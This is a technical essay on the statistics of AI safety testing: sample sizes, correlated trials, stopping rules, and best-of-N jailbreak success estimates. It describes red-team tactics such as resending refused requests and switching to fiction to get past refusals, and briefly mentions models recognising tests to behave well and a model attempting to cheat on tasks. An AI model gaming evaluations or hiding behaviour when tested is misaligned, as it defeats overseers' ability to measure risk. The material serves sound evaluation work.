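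Repeating the trial would probably not change the main verdict. If the internet group again had 5 completions among 76, the language-model group would need about 16 among its next 77 to make the combined difference significant. Starting from a uniform prior and the first result, the chance of this is about 0.3%. The verdict of "no significant difference" is stable, but only because the trial is too small to detect a moderate benefit. By the usual approximation, the team would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. To detect a rise to 1.4 times that rate, it would need about 1,300 in each group, or some 400,000 hours of scheduled work.

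Another trial would be much more likely to change the finding on cell culture than any of the others. In the language-model group, 68.8% of participants completed this task, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). A second trial of the same size would have roughly a 70% chance of making the combined result significant. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was already significant. But changing this finding would also be worth the least, because cell culture is a common laboratory skill and a regulator worried about viruses would probably make the same decision either way.

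A developer also has to consider the delay from running a larger trial. The language-model group received new models twice during the eight weeks, as OpenAI and Anthropic released them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst risk from leading models. A trial of 2,600 people would give a more precise answer, but most users would have replaced the tested models by the time it finished.

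### Ten attempts at a simulated network

Each trial on the AI Security Institute's network range, a simulated company network called The Last Ones, takes a lot of computing rather than human labor. A model has to carry out a 32-step attack, which the institute thinks would take a human expert 20 hours, and each run may use up to 100 million tokens. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

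Those ten runs are enough to show that the model can complete the attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds, with an exact 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. Narrowing this to ten percentage points either way would take about 80 runs, or up to eight billion tokens. A defender would probably prepare for the attack the same way at a success rate of 20% as at 50%, and if so, the extra runs would prevent very little loss.

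More runs matter when comparing models. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer version may well be better, but these figures alone are weak evidence of it. Assuming a uniform prior, the original version would have had about a 14% chance of completing the range at least six times in ten more runs. To distinguish a 60% success rate from a 30% one with reasonable confidence, the institute would need about 40 runs of each model. Its stronger evidence came from a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never completed and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

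Longer runs could change the findings more than additional runs of the same length. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute found that performance kept rising with the computing budget, with no plateau. A model that fails within 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with more. The ranges also lack active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so only a different range would show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

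### A shortage of long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model often fails, and METR has been running out of them. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 only five of METR's 228 tasks would take an expert 16 hours or more. METR said its measurement of Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

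There is good evidence that leading models can complete many software tasks that take people several hours, but not for how far beyond 16 hours the strongest models reach. Repeating the existing tasks would hardly help. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR already runs each task six times, and models tend to either solve a task every time or never solve it. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third of them and never solved another third.

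Extra repeats of the same tasks can add little. Suppose a model solves all five of the longest tasks every time, and treat the five as a random sample of tasks of that length. By the exact version of the rule of three, the model could still be unable to solve up to 45% of such tasks, whether METR runs each of the five six times or sixty. The model would have to solve all of 29 different tasks to bring that bound below 10%.

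Adding tasks has narrowed an interval before. In January, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR still called the intervals "very wide", and it had measured human completion times for only five of the 31.

Such tasks are expensive to create and run. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere for human labour, one expert's attempt at a 16-hour task costs $2,400, and METR may need several attempts to time the task reliably. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let models spend up to $10,000 a run in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. If 29 new tasks needed six runs each at that price, testing one model would cost $1.74 million. Time can be as limited as money. METR (2026) had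 10 business days of access for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of these asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Thousands more runs on the old software tasks would not have revealed this weakness.

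More runs also don't settle how long the tasks take people, or how well those times measure difficulty for AI models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals for time horizons by 14%, and that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR could reduce the uncertainty in the human times by paying more people to attempt the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with human time outside that range. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours. METR (2026)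 also acknowledged that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat.

### Planned interim looks

When trials are this expensive, testers have a strong reason to stop early if the remaining trials are unlikely to change the verdict. The closest medical precedent is the single-arm trial with a yes-or-no outcome, in which doctors compare a drug's response rate with a fixed target. *Bayesian Sequential Monitoring of Single-Arm Trials* describes two ways to decide when to stop. One uses the current probability that the drug meets the target, and the other uses the predicted result of the completed trial. Researchers mostly use the prediction to abandon trials that are likely to fail, but also to stop recruiting early or change the planned size.

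A developer could plan 400 trials, check the results after 200, and fail the model at that point if its chance of passing after all 400 is below 5%. If the model has failed ten trials by then, that chance is 1%, and the developer can skip the remaining 200. Stopping this way can't increase the number of bad models that pass, because it can only end in a fail. Stopping early to pass a model can increase that number, so the thresholds have to allow for both the interim and final checks. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* recommends choosing the thresholds by simulating how often the whole procedure would reach the wrong verdict.

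The added assumption is that the remaining trials will resemble the completed ones. The heart trial described above violated it, since the treatment worked better later. Hong and colleagues' trial would have violated it too, because the team released tasks at different times, and participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt to produce a virus. If the team had looked at the results after three weeks, they would have had almost nothing to count, but they might still have seen that beginners were progressing much more slowly than expected, in time to extend the trial or recruit more people.

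### Cheaper proxy tests

A second way to save money is to measure something that happens more often than the outcome of interest. Only nine people in Hong and colleagues' trial completed the core sequence, but everyone got some distance through the tasks. When the team divided the work into 22 steps, the language-model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. The probability that language models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Measuring partial progress thus provided much more information from the same participants, with no extra laboratory time.

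Attempts at the network range can be scored in the same way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one a model reaches, so an unfinished run still contributes to the result.

Testers who use a proxy assume that gains on it lead to gains in the outcome they care about. That assumption looks doubtful in the laboratory trial. The language-model group was ahead at nearly every step but slightly behind in completing the core sequence, although with only nine completions that gap could easily be chance. Written benchmarks were worse proxies. The leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, but Hong and colleagues found no matching improvement in what beginners could do at the bench.

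A proxy can also miss an ability. When Mythos Preview first failed at Cooling Tower, it had got stuck on the ordinary computers in the way and never had a proper chance to attack the industrial equipment. Milestones would have recorded no progress on the industrial part, which might wrongly suggest that the model was bad at it. A developer should therefore check a proxy against at least a few complete trials, and be most careful when the proxy gives reassuring results.

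### Borrowing from earlier models

Developers can also reuse trials of earlier models, usually giving each one less weight than a trial of the new model. Suppose the new model failed 4 times in 200 trials and the previous model failed twice in 200. If the testers count each earlier trial as half a trial, they add 1 failure and 99 clean trials to the new model's record. The probability that the new model's failure rate is 5% or more then falls from 2.6% to 0.2% without any further trials.

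The testers assume that the two models fail at similar rates, and the discount reflects how strongly they believe this. The new model's 200 trials cannot show that one half is the right discount. A developer who chose the discount after seeing both results could produce almost any probability it wanted.

In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) observes that models' results are correlated, which makes the uncertainty in comparisons between models somewhat smaller than the uncertainty in each result. This supports using earlier models to learn which tasks are hard, but gives less support for assuming that a new model will fail as often as its predecessor.

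The two versions of Mythos Preview show how quickly the assumption that earlier results still apply can fail. They shared a name, and the institute reported on them within about a month of each other, but only the newer one completed Cooling Tower. Testers who relied on the earlier version's failures there would have underestimated the newer version's danger. Reusing earlier results seems safest when they count against the new model, because wrongly assuming the models are similar then leads to unnecessary caution instead of a premature release.

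## Trials that are not independent

The calculations for clean runs and stopping rules mostly multiply the probabilities of outcomes in separate trials. This is correct only if the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities for the next. Safety tests often break this condition. Testers write many prompts from one template, sample several answers to the same prompt, and choose each red-team probe based on the result of the last. A fault in the test environment, or the model detecting that it is being tested, may also affect every trial. Related trials tend to pass or fail together, so 500 of them can provide as little information as 20 independent ones.

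### Prompts built from one template

Testers might write a family of 25 prompts by putting 25 different substances into one sentence that asks for dangerous instructions. A model that refuses the first few will probably refuse the rest. The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a family are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the failure rate is 1% and ρ is 0.1, a prompt has a 10.9% chance of failing when another prompt in its family has failed.

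For a family of $m$ prompts with failure rate $p$, the variance of the number of failures is

$$m\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the trials were independent. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Even a weak correlation matters in a large family. With ρ = 0.1, Kaur gets a design effect of 1.9 for families of 10 and 3.4 for families of 25.

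Now suppose a model passes 500 trials, made up of 20 families of 25, and ρ is 0.1. The effective sample size is 500/3.4, or 147. It is tempting to put 147 into the formula for independent trials, but Kaur warns that this is only a rough approximation. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For an average rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1, the distribution's parameters are 0.09 and 8.91, and the chance that all 20 families are clean is

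$$\left[\prod_{j=0}^{24}\frac{8.91+j}{9+j}\right]^{20} \approx 0.884^{20} \approx 8\%.$$

| How the tester treats the 500 trials | Chance of a clean run at a failure rate of 1% | One-sided 95% upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| As independent | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| With a beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.1 | 8% | 1.2% |
| As 147 independent trials | 23% | 2.0% |
| As 20 families that pass or fail as a whole | 82% | 14% |

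The second and third rows differ because the design effect describes only the variance, while the chance of a clean run depends on how many families contain a failure. At a failure rate of 1%, the tester expects five failures in 500 trials. Replacing the 500 trials with 147 amounts to assuming that failures come in equal groups of 3.4, so a run contains about 1.5 groups on average. In the beta-binomial model, about half the families with any failure have exactly one, and a few have many. These families average 2.1 failures each, so a run contains about 2.3 of them on average and is less likely to be clean.

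The beta-binomial figure also depends on an assumption about how failure rates vary across families. If about 9% of families instead have a failure rate of 10.9% and the rest never fail, the overall rate is still 1% and ρ is still 0.1, but the chance of a clean run is 16%. Only the last row of the table gives a bound that holds for any correlation within families, provided the testers drew the families independently.

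Testers can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because when every outcome is the same, the data don't show whether failures would have clustered. They have to estimate it from a model that does fail, such as a predecessor or a positive control, or assume a cautious value. Under the beta-binomial model, the chance of a clean run rises from 8% to 29% when ρ = 0.3. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by developers, Kaur found none that reported how its trials depended on one another.

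Adding new families of prompts helps more than adding prompts to existing families. If the testers double the size of each family to 50 prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate still has a 3.1% chance of passing all 1,000 trials. If they instead add 20 new families of 25 prompts each, the chance is 0.7%, the same as for 500 independent trials.

### Clustered standard errors

When a test does produce failures, the tester can allow for families without choosing a value of ρ. The usual advice comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language-model testing. The tester subtracts the overall average $\bar{s}$ from each score, adds up the differences within each family, and then squares and adds the family totals:

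$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Bigr)^2}.$$

If five of the 500 trials fail, the clustered standard error is 0.97 percentage points when all five failures are in one family and 0.39 when they are in five different families. The ordinary formula gives 0.44 in both cases because it does not account for which family each failure is in.

Miller measured the difference on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has each mathematics problem in ten languages. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from his figures, and the values of ρ assume that all groups in a benchmark are the same size.

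| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Effective number of questions | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 | 0.09 |

These tests measure ability, and their scores are far higher than a typical failure rate, so the correlations might not apply to rare harmful answers. But the correlations suggest that 0.1 is not an especially pessimistic value for families of related prompts.

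A Python library, *evalci* (2026), applies Miller's method to the output of common testing programs. The method itself is unsuitable for clean runs, because with no failures every difference in the formula is zero, and so is the standard error. It is also unreliable with few families, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and uses a 20-question benchmark as an example. A test with 500 prompts in 20 families has a similar problem, since only the families are independent.

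### Repeated answers to one prompt

Several answers to one prompt also form a family, even if the tester samples each in a fresh conversation. As with METR's longest tasks, repeating a prompt gives no information about the others. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With $K$ answers per question, the variance of the average score is $(1+2/K)/3$ times the variance with one answer. Two answers cut the variance by a third and four by a half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Here ρ = 1/3, so 1,000 answers from 100 questions give about as much precision as 250 independent ones.

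A tester could make the repeats agree by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer. Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise because it changes the model's behaviour, and in one of his examples it triples the variance between questions. In safety tests, a lower temperature could also hide a harmful answer that appears only occasionally at the normal setting.

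Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for that rate. The model gave five answers to each prompt, and counting all 1,640 answers as separate trials would wrongly lower the upper end to 0.62%.

If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt as a case, the model gave between 4 and 20 harmful answers to the four prompts, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% across all answers. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half its answers to one of these prompts. If the other three were similar and the remaining 324 never failed, ρ would be about 0.5, and the 1,640 answers would give about as much information as 550 independent ones. Anthropic could have resolved this uncertainty by publishing the number of harmful answers.

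### A campaign of 100 probes

In a red-team campaign, the trials depend on each other because testers use the results of earlier probes to choose later ones. An expert who finds that the model refuses direct requests might switch to fiction, discover a story format that works, and use it for the next 40 probes. Forty failures in 100 probes would then mostly show how early the expert found the format. Another expert who never thought of it might report no failures. Neither count estimates how often the model fails on any defined set of prompts, so the formulas for independent trials don't apply.

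Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, whose outcome is whether the expert found a way to produce the harm. Treating 100 unsuccessful probes as independent trials gives an upper bound of 2.95% on the failure rate per probe, whereas treating them as one unsuccessful campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that a fresh campaign would succeed. Ten unsuccessful campaigns lower that bound to 26%, and 29 lower it to just below 10%. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting probes as trials. A single campaign can still be good evidence if a positive control has shown that the procedure works.

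A replication counts as a second trial only if nothing carries over from the first. The second expert shouldn't see the first one's notes or successful prompts, and testers should clear any files or memory that the tested model kept. If the attacker is an AI model that learns during the campaign, testers should reset it. The tested model must also stay the same, so a campaign against a patched version is not a replication.

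Even a proper replication may repeat the same blind spots. Ten runs of one attack program with different random seeds show only how often that program succeeds. Similarly, ten experts who learned from the same manual may all overlook the same attack. A claim about red-teamers in general requires a varied sample of them.

### Software that fails in bursts

Engineers who test control software for power stations and spacecraft were studying this problem well before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini's *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, lists several reasons why one failure makes another more likely. A failure may corrupt data that the program keeps for its next run. An overloaded computer will probably still be overloaded a moment later. The inputs may have moved into a region that the program handles badly. Bishop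 gives experimental and theoretical evidence for such regions, which he calls "blob" defects, in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*. A program whose inputs change gradually can run for a long time without failing, then fail repeatedly once the inputs enter one of these regions.

When an AI agent works through 50 tasks in one simulated office, a damaged file or a misleading note may carry over from one task to the next, and a broken tool will affect every task that needs it.

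According to the manual, which draws on Strigini's 1996 work on correlated failures, positive correlation between tests tends to make estimates of the failure rate too optimistic, while positive correlation in use tends to make predictions of failure-free running time too pessimistic. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of steps and a session has 100 steps. If the steps were independent, only 37% of sessions would be free of failures. If failures come in bursts of ten, about 90% of sessions would be. When tests and use are both correlated, the prediction can be wrong in either direction.

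Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing a trial long enough for trials to be independent in real use, such as a whole space mission instead of one command. Testers can also reset the software between runs, use runs far apart in time, or count each burst of failures as one event. For an agent, the natural trial may therefore be a complete session in a fresh environment. If sessions differ in ways that testers don't understand, many short sessions are better than a few long ones, which might all be of the same kind.

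### A cause shared by every trial

Resetting the environment doesn't help if the same cause returns every time. Suppose there is a probability $h$ that something makes every trial look safe, whatever the model would do in real use. The scorer might be broken, or the model might recognise the test and behave well throughout. The chance that a model with failure rate $p$ produces a clean run is then

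$$h+(1-h)(1-p)^n.$$

With $h$ = 10% and a failure rate of 1%, the chance that an unsafe model passes every trial is 10.6% after 500 trials and 10.0% after 5,000. A clean run of any length can therefore reduce the odds that the model is unsafe at most tenfold. Testing in several independently built environments would help against a broken scorer, but less against test recognition, since a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others.

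Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out how even a small doubt about independence affects an evaluator's confidence. They use a model of linked trials by the statistician Jerome Klotz, in which every trial has the same overall failure rate $x$, and a trial that follows a failure fails with probability $\lambda$. The chance of $n$ clean trials is

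$$L=(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda$ equals the failure rate $x$, the trials are independent. With a failure rate of 1% and 500 trials, the chance of a clean run, $L$, is 0.7% if the trials are independent, 8% if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and 60% if $\lambda$ is 0.9. If $\lambda$ is 1, every trial repeats the outcome of the first, so $L$ is 99% for any number of trials.

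Salako and Zhao consider an evaluator who is mostly confident that the trials are independent, but allows a 5% chance of positive correlation and a 5% chance of negative correlation. They then find the lowest confidence in the system consistent with these beliefs. Their example uses a failure limit of one in 10,000, a target from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. As clean trials accumulate, the lowest confidence at first stays close to the figure for independent trials, then rises more slowly, reaches a peak and falls towards zero. They prove that this fall eventually happens whenever the evaluator allows any chance of positive correlation. Doubts about negative correlation have no noticeable effect.

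When trials might not be independent, more clean results can make it less likely that a model is acceptable. Suppose an evaluator sees a 90% chance that the model is acceptable and fails in 0.1% of trials, and a 5% chance that it is unacceptable and fails in 1%. In the remaining 5%, the model has the same unacceptable failure rate, but the test is faulty and every trial repeats the first. After 200 trials without a failure, the probability that the model is acceptable rises to 93%. It falls to 87% after 1,000 and 47% after 3,000. Even an acceptable model would be expected to fail about three times in 3,000 trials, so a faulty test is then the more likely explanation for the lack of failures.

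In the same example, a single failure among the 3,000 trials would make the evaluator almost certain that the model is acceptable, because it would rule out the faulty test. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests with some failures, and finds that in some situations a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with a few. It also warns that an evaluator who isn't confident enough in the system beforehand may find testing futile, because good results will eventually lower their confidence.

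This is a worst case, and evaluators needn't adopt it as their belief. The fall to zero also depends on the assumption that every system fails sometimes. If evaluators allow some probability that the system has no faults, preliminary results by Salako and Zhao suggest that the figures stay much closer to those for independent trials. Their model links each trial only to the one before, so it can't represent a family of prompts scattered through a test. The practical advice still seems sound. When a clean run is longer than even a good model should manage, testers should check that the test can register a failure before running more trials.

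### Which stopping rules survive

Some stopping rules remain valid when trials are dependent. A rule based on bets keeps its error guarantee if an unsafe model's chance of failing each trial, given all earlier results, is at least the limit. The simple rule for clean runs also holds under this condition. If every trial has at least a 1% chance of failing given the earlier results, the chance of 299 clean trials is at most 5%, however the trials are related.

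Results for prompts from the same family may not be independent. In the beta-binomial example, after 24 prompts from one family without a failure, the next prompt from that family has only a 0.27% chance of failing, although the average failure rate across families is 1%. If testers run one family after another and stop after 299 trials without a failure, they will pass such a model more than one time in five.

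Testers can restore the guarantee by using one prompt from each of 299 independently drawn families. If they trust the beta-binomial model and ρ = 0.1, they can instead use 25 prompts from each of 25 families, which takes 625 prompts but far fewer templates. They need no correction if they draw every prompt at random from one large pool and make a claim only about that pool. The families matter when the developer extends the finding to templates outside the pool.

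For the UK AI Security Institute's optstop program, Pilditch requires that items be shuffled and that observations within each group be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The program models differences between items and between repeats but not between templates, so its intervals may still be too narrow for a claim about new templates. Testers can make each template a separate group, but they then need more trials.

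Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, examine how much more testing a cautious regulator should require after a system fails. Their example is the shutdown software of a nuclear reactor, which had to be shown with 99% confidence to fail in fewer than one in 1,000 demands. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 clean trials. If the software fails, engineers must fix the fault and test again. Requiring the same 4,602 trials from the repaired version is too lenient after an early failure, though it might seem strict. The repaired software needs 5,635 further clean trials if the failure came on trial 1,000, but only 2,033 if it came on the last trial.

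Littlewood and Wright prefer a rule based on predicted performance. It requires about a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed, which also takes 4,602 clean trials at first. After $j$ failures in $N$ trials, the predicted chance of $n_0$ further successes is roughly

$$\left(\frac{N}{N+n_0}\right)^{j+1},$$

so the total number of trials has to grow almost in proportion to $j+1$. With one failure it is 9,229. The second test is therefore always longer than the first, even when the failure came on the very last trial.

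These rules are conservative about failures, but they assume independent trials. Littlewood and Wright considered this reasonable for a reactor, where demands are rare and the system restarts after each one. They warn that testers who run trials in batches by type of accident, instead of in random order, must finish all the planned trials before they stop, because the first failure in a sorted list may not be the first in a random one. The total number of failures is still valid, so testers can use it to set the length of the next test. An AI developer that runs its prompts one harm category at a time should follow the same rule.

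The rules also assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This assumption is cautious if the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad repair could introduce a new fault and make the software much less reliable. Retraining a language model can change its answers to many unrelated prompts, so a developer has less reason than a reactor engineer to count trials run before the repair.

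## Repeated attempts on the same request, from a few tries to deployment scale

Repeating a prompt tells testers little about other prompts, but an attacker may need an answer to only one prompt. If the model refuses a harmful request, the attacker can send it again, or send hundreds of versions of it at once, and use any answer that complies. A model that refuses 99% of the time may therefore give little protection.

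The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows the behaviour in question. If this probability is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. For $p$ = 1%, this is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. A short test will therefore probably miss a rare failure that a persistent attacker will almost certainly find.

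The attack success rate at $N$, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. All $N$ attempts on a request make up one trial here. Trying each request once measures only ASR@1, the ordinary success rate, and models with the same ASR@1 can differ widely at larger $N$. Suppose two models both have an ASR@1 of 1%. The first has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt, whatever the request, while the second always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the others. After 100 attempts on each request, the success rate is 63% against the first model and still 1% against the second.

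### How fast the success rate grows

Real models fall between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Averaging the chance of $N$ straight refusals over this distribution gives

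$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \;\approx\; 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation is good once $N$ is large compared with $\beta$. Ten times as many attempts then multiply the share of requests that have held out by $10^{-\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have success probabilities close to zero. Those requests hold out longest, so the success rate grows slowly. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

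The table shows the exact formula's results for three of the pairs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that Feng and colleagues fitted. ADV-LLM and Augmentation are two published attacks.

| Attack and model | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Measured at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 49% | 65% | 76% | 75% |
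| Augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 50% | 77% | 90% | 93% |
| Augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 35% | 82% | 97% | 98% |

The ranking of the two attacks reverses between one attempt and 1,000. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeds almost twice as often as Augmentation on the first attempt, but Augmentation had overtaken it by the 15th attempt in the measurements. A developer who ranked these attacks by single attempts would prepare for the wrong one. Comparing two safeguards by single attempts carries the same risk, since the safeguard that blocks more first attempts may let through more requests after repeated attempts.

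The intra-cluster correlation explains much of the difference. For a beta distribution it equals $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, or about 0.6 for ADV-LLM and 0.3 for Augmentation on GPT-4.1-mini. When repeated attempts on the same request have very similar outcomes, an attacker who has failed several times will probably fail again.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Measuring ASR@1000 directly on 159 requests can take 159,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, predicts it from a tenth as many. Testers make $n$ attempts on each request and count the successes. They find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ under which those counts are most probable, using the beta-binomial model from the previous section. They then start from the measured success rate at $n$ and extrapolate:

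$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 77% of requests have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts each and $\alpha$ is 0.37, SABER would predict that the share that has never succeeded falls from 23% to $0.23\times10^{-0.37}$, or about 10%, after 1,000 attempts. The predicted success rate would then be about 90%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. In each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values, then gave SABER a random 100 of them. Its predictions of ASR@1000 were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, based on the 12 errors in the paper's table, although the introduction gives 1.25. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

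A simpler method takes each request's observed success rate as its true probability, and its average error was 12.04 points. It goes wrong on requests with no observed successes, because it predicts that they will never succeed. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but only a 0.7% chance of none in 1,000. SABER uses the other requests to estimate how many of those with no observed successes have a small but nonzero probability of success.

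Most of SABER's remaining errors are in the dangerous direction. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this bias but can't yet explain it. A developer who uses the method to show that a success rate stays below some limit should leave a margin of several points.

When the total number of attempts is fixed, making more attempts per request means testing fewer requests. With about 800 attempts in total, 80 requests with ten attempts each gave an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.4 for 159 requests with five attempts and 3.5 for 40 requests with 20. These differences are small. In simulations with no limit on the number of requests, about ten attempts per request gave the most precise estimate of $\alpha$. This agrees with the earlier advice to add requests before adding repeats, except that a single attempt per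 request can't show how much the requests differ.

A developer can also turn the formula round and ask how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of requests:

$$N_{95} \approx n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}n}{0.05}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Feng and colleagues report three cases, in which SABER predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These were easy tests, since SABER already had data from 200 attempts per request. Longer forecasts can be very unstable when $\alpha$ is small, because the exponent is $1/\alpha$. For example, ADV-LLM succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts each. Reaching 95% would take about 20 million attempts per request if $\alpha$ is 0.16, but only about 3 million if it is 0.20.

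The beta distribution is also an assumption. It fitted nine of the 12 combinations at the usual 5% level, and Feng and colleagues report that the others had unusually many requests that almost never or almost always succeeded. More seriously, it implies that every request will eventually succeed. For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, the formula predicts a success rate of 92% after a million attempts. If a fifth of the requests were immune, the rate could never pass 80%, and the results at 1,000 attempts are consistent with both possibilities. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that includes a share of immune requests, but it is hard to tell from 100 attempts whether a request is immune or succeeds once in 10,000. SABER's accuracy at 1,000 attempts, ten times the number tested, is therefore good evidence for its predictions in that range but weak evidence for its predictions at a million.

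The experiments covered two fairly small models and one benchmark, and used fixed attacks, in which earlier results don't change later attempts. An attacker who adapts could do better than the curve predicts.

### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

SABER keeps the requests fixed and increases the number of attempts. In deployment, the number of different queries also grows, and some of the new ones will have much higher elicitation probabilities than any the developer tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Anthropic, tries to predict how high those probabilities will go.

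They first measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour. A query that produced a refusal may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of producing something harmful, so the probabilities give much more information than a list of passes. In most of their experiments, the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence. Testers with access to the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of a given sentence directly, without sampling a million answers.

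They then convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. They keep only the ten highest scores. For each of these they work out $S(\psi)$, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

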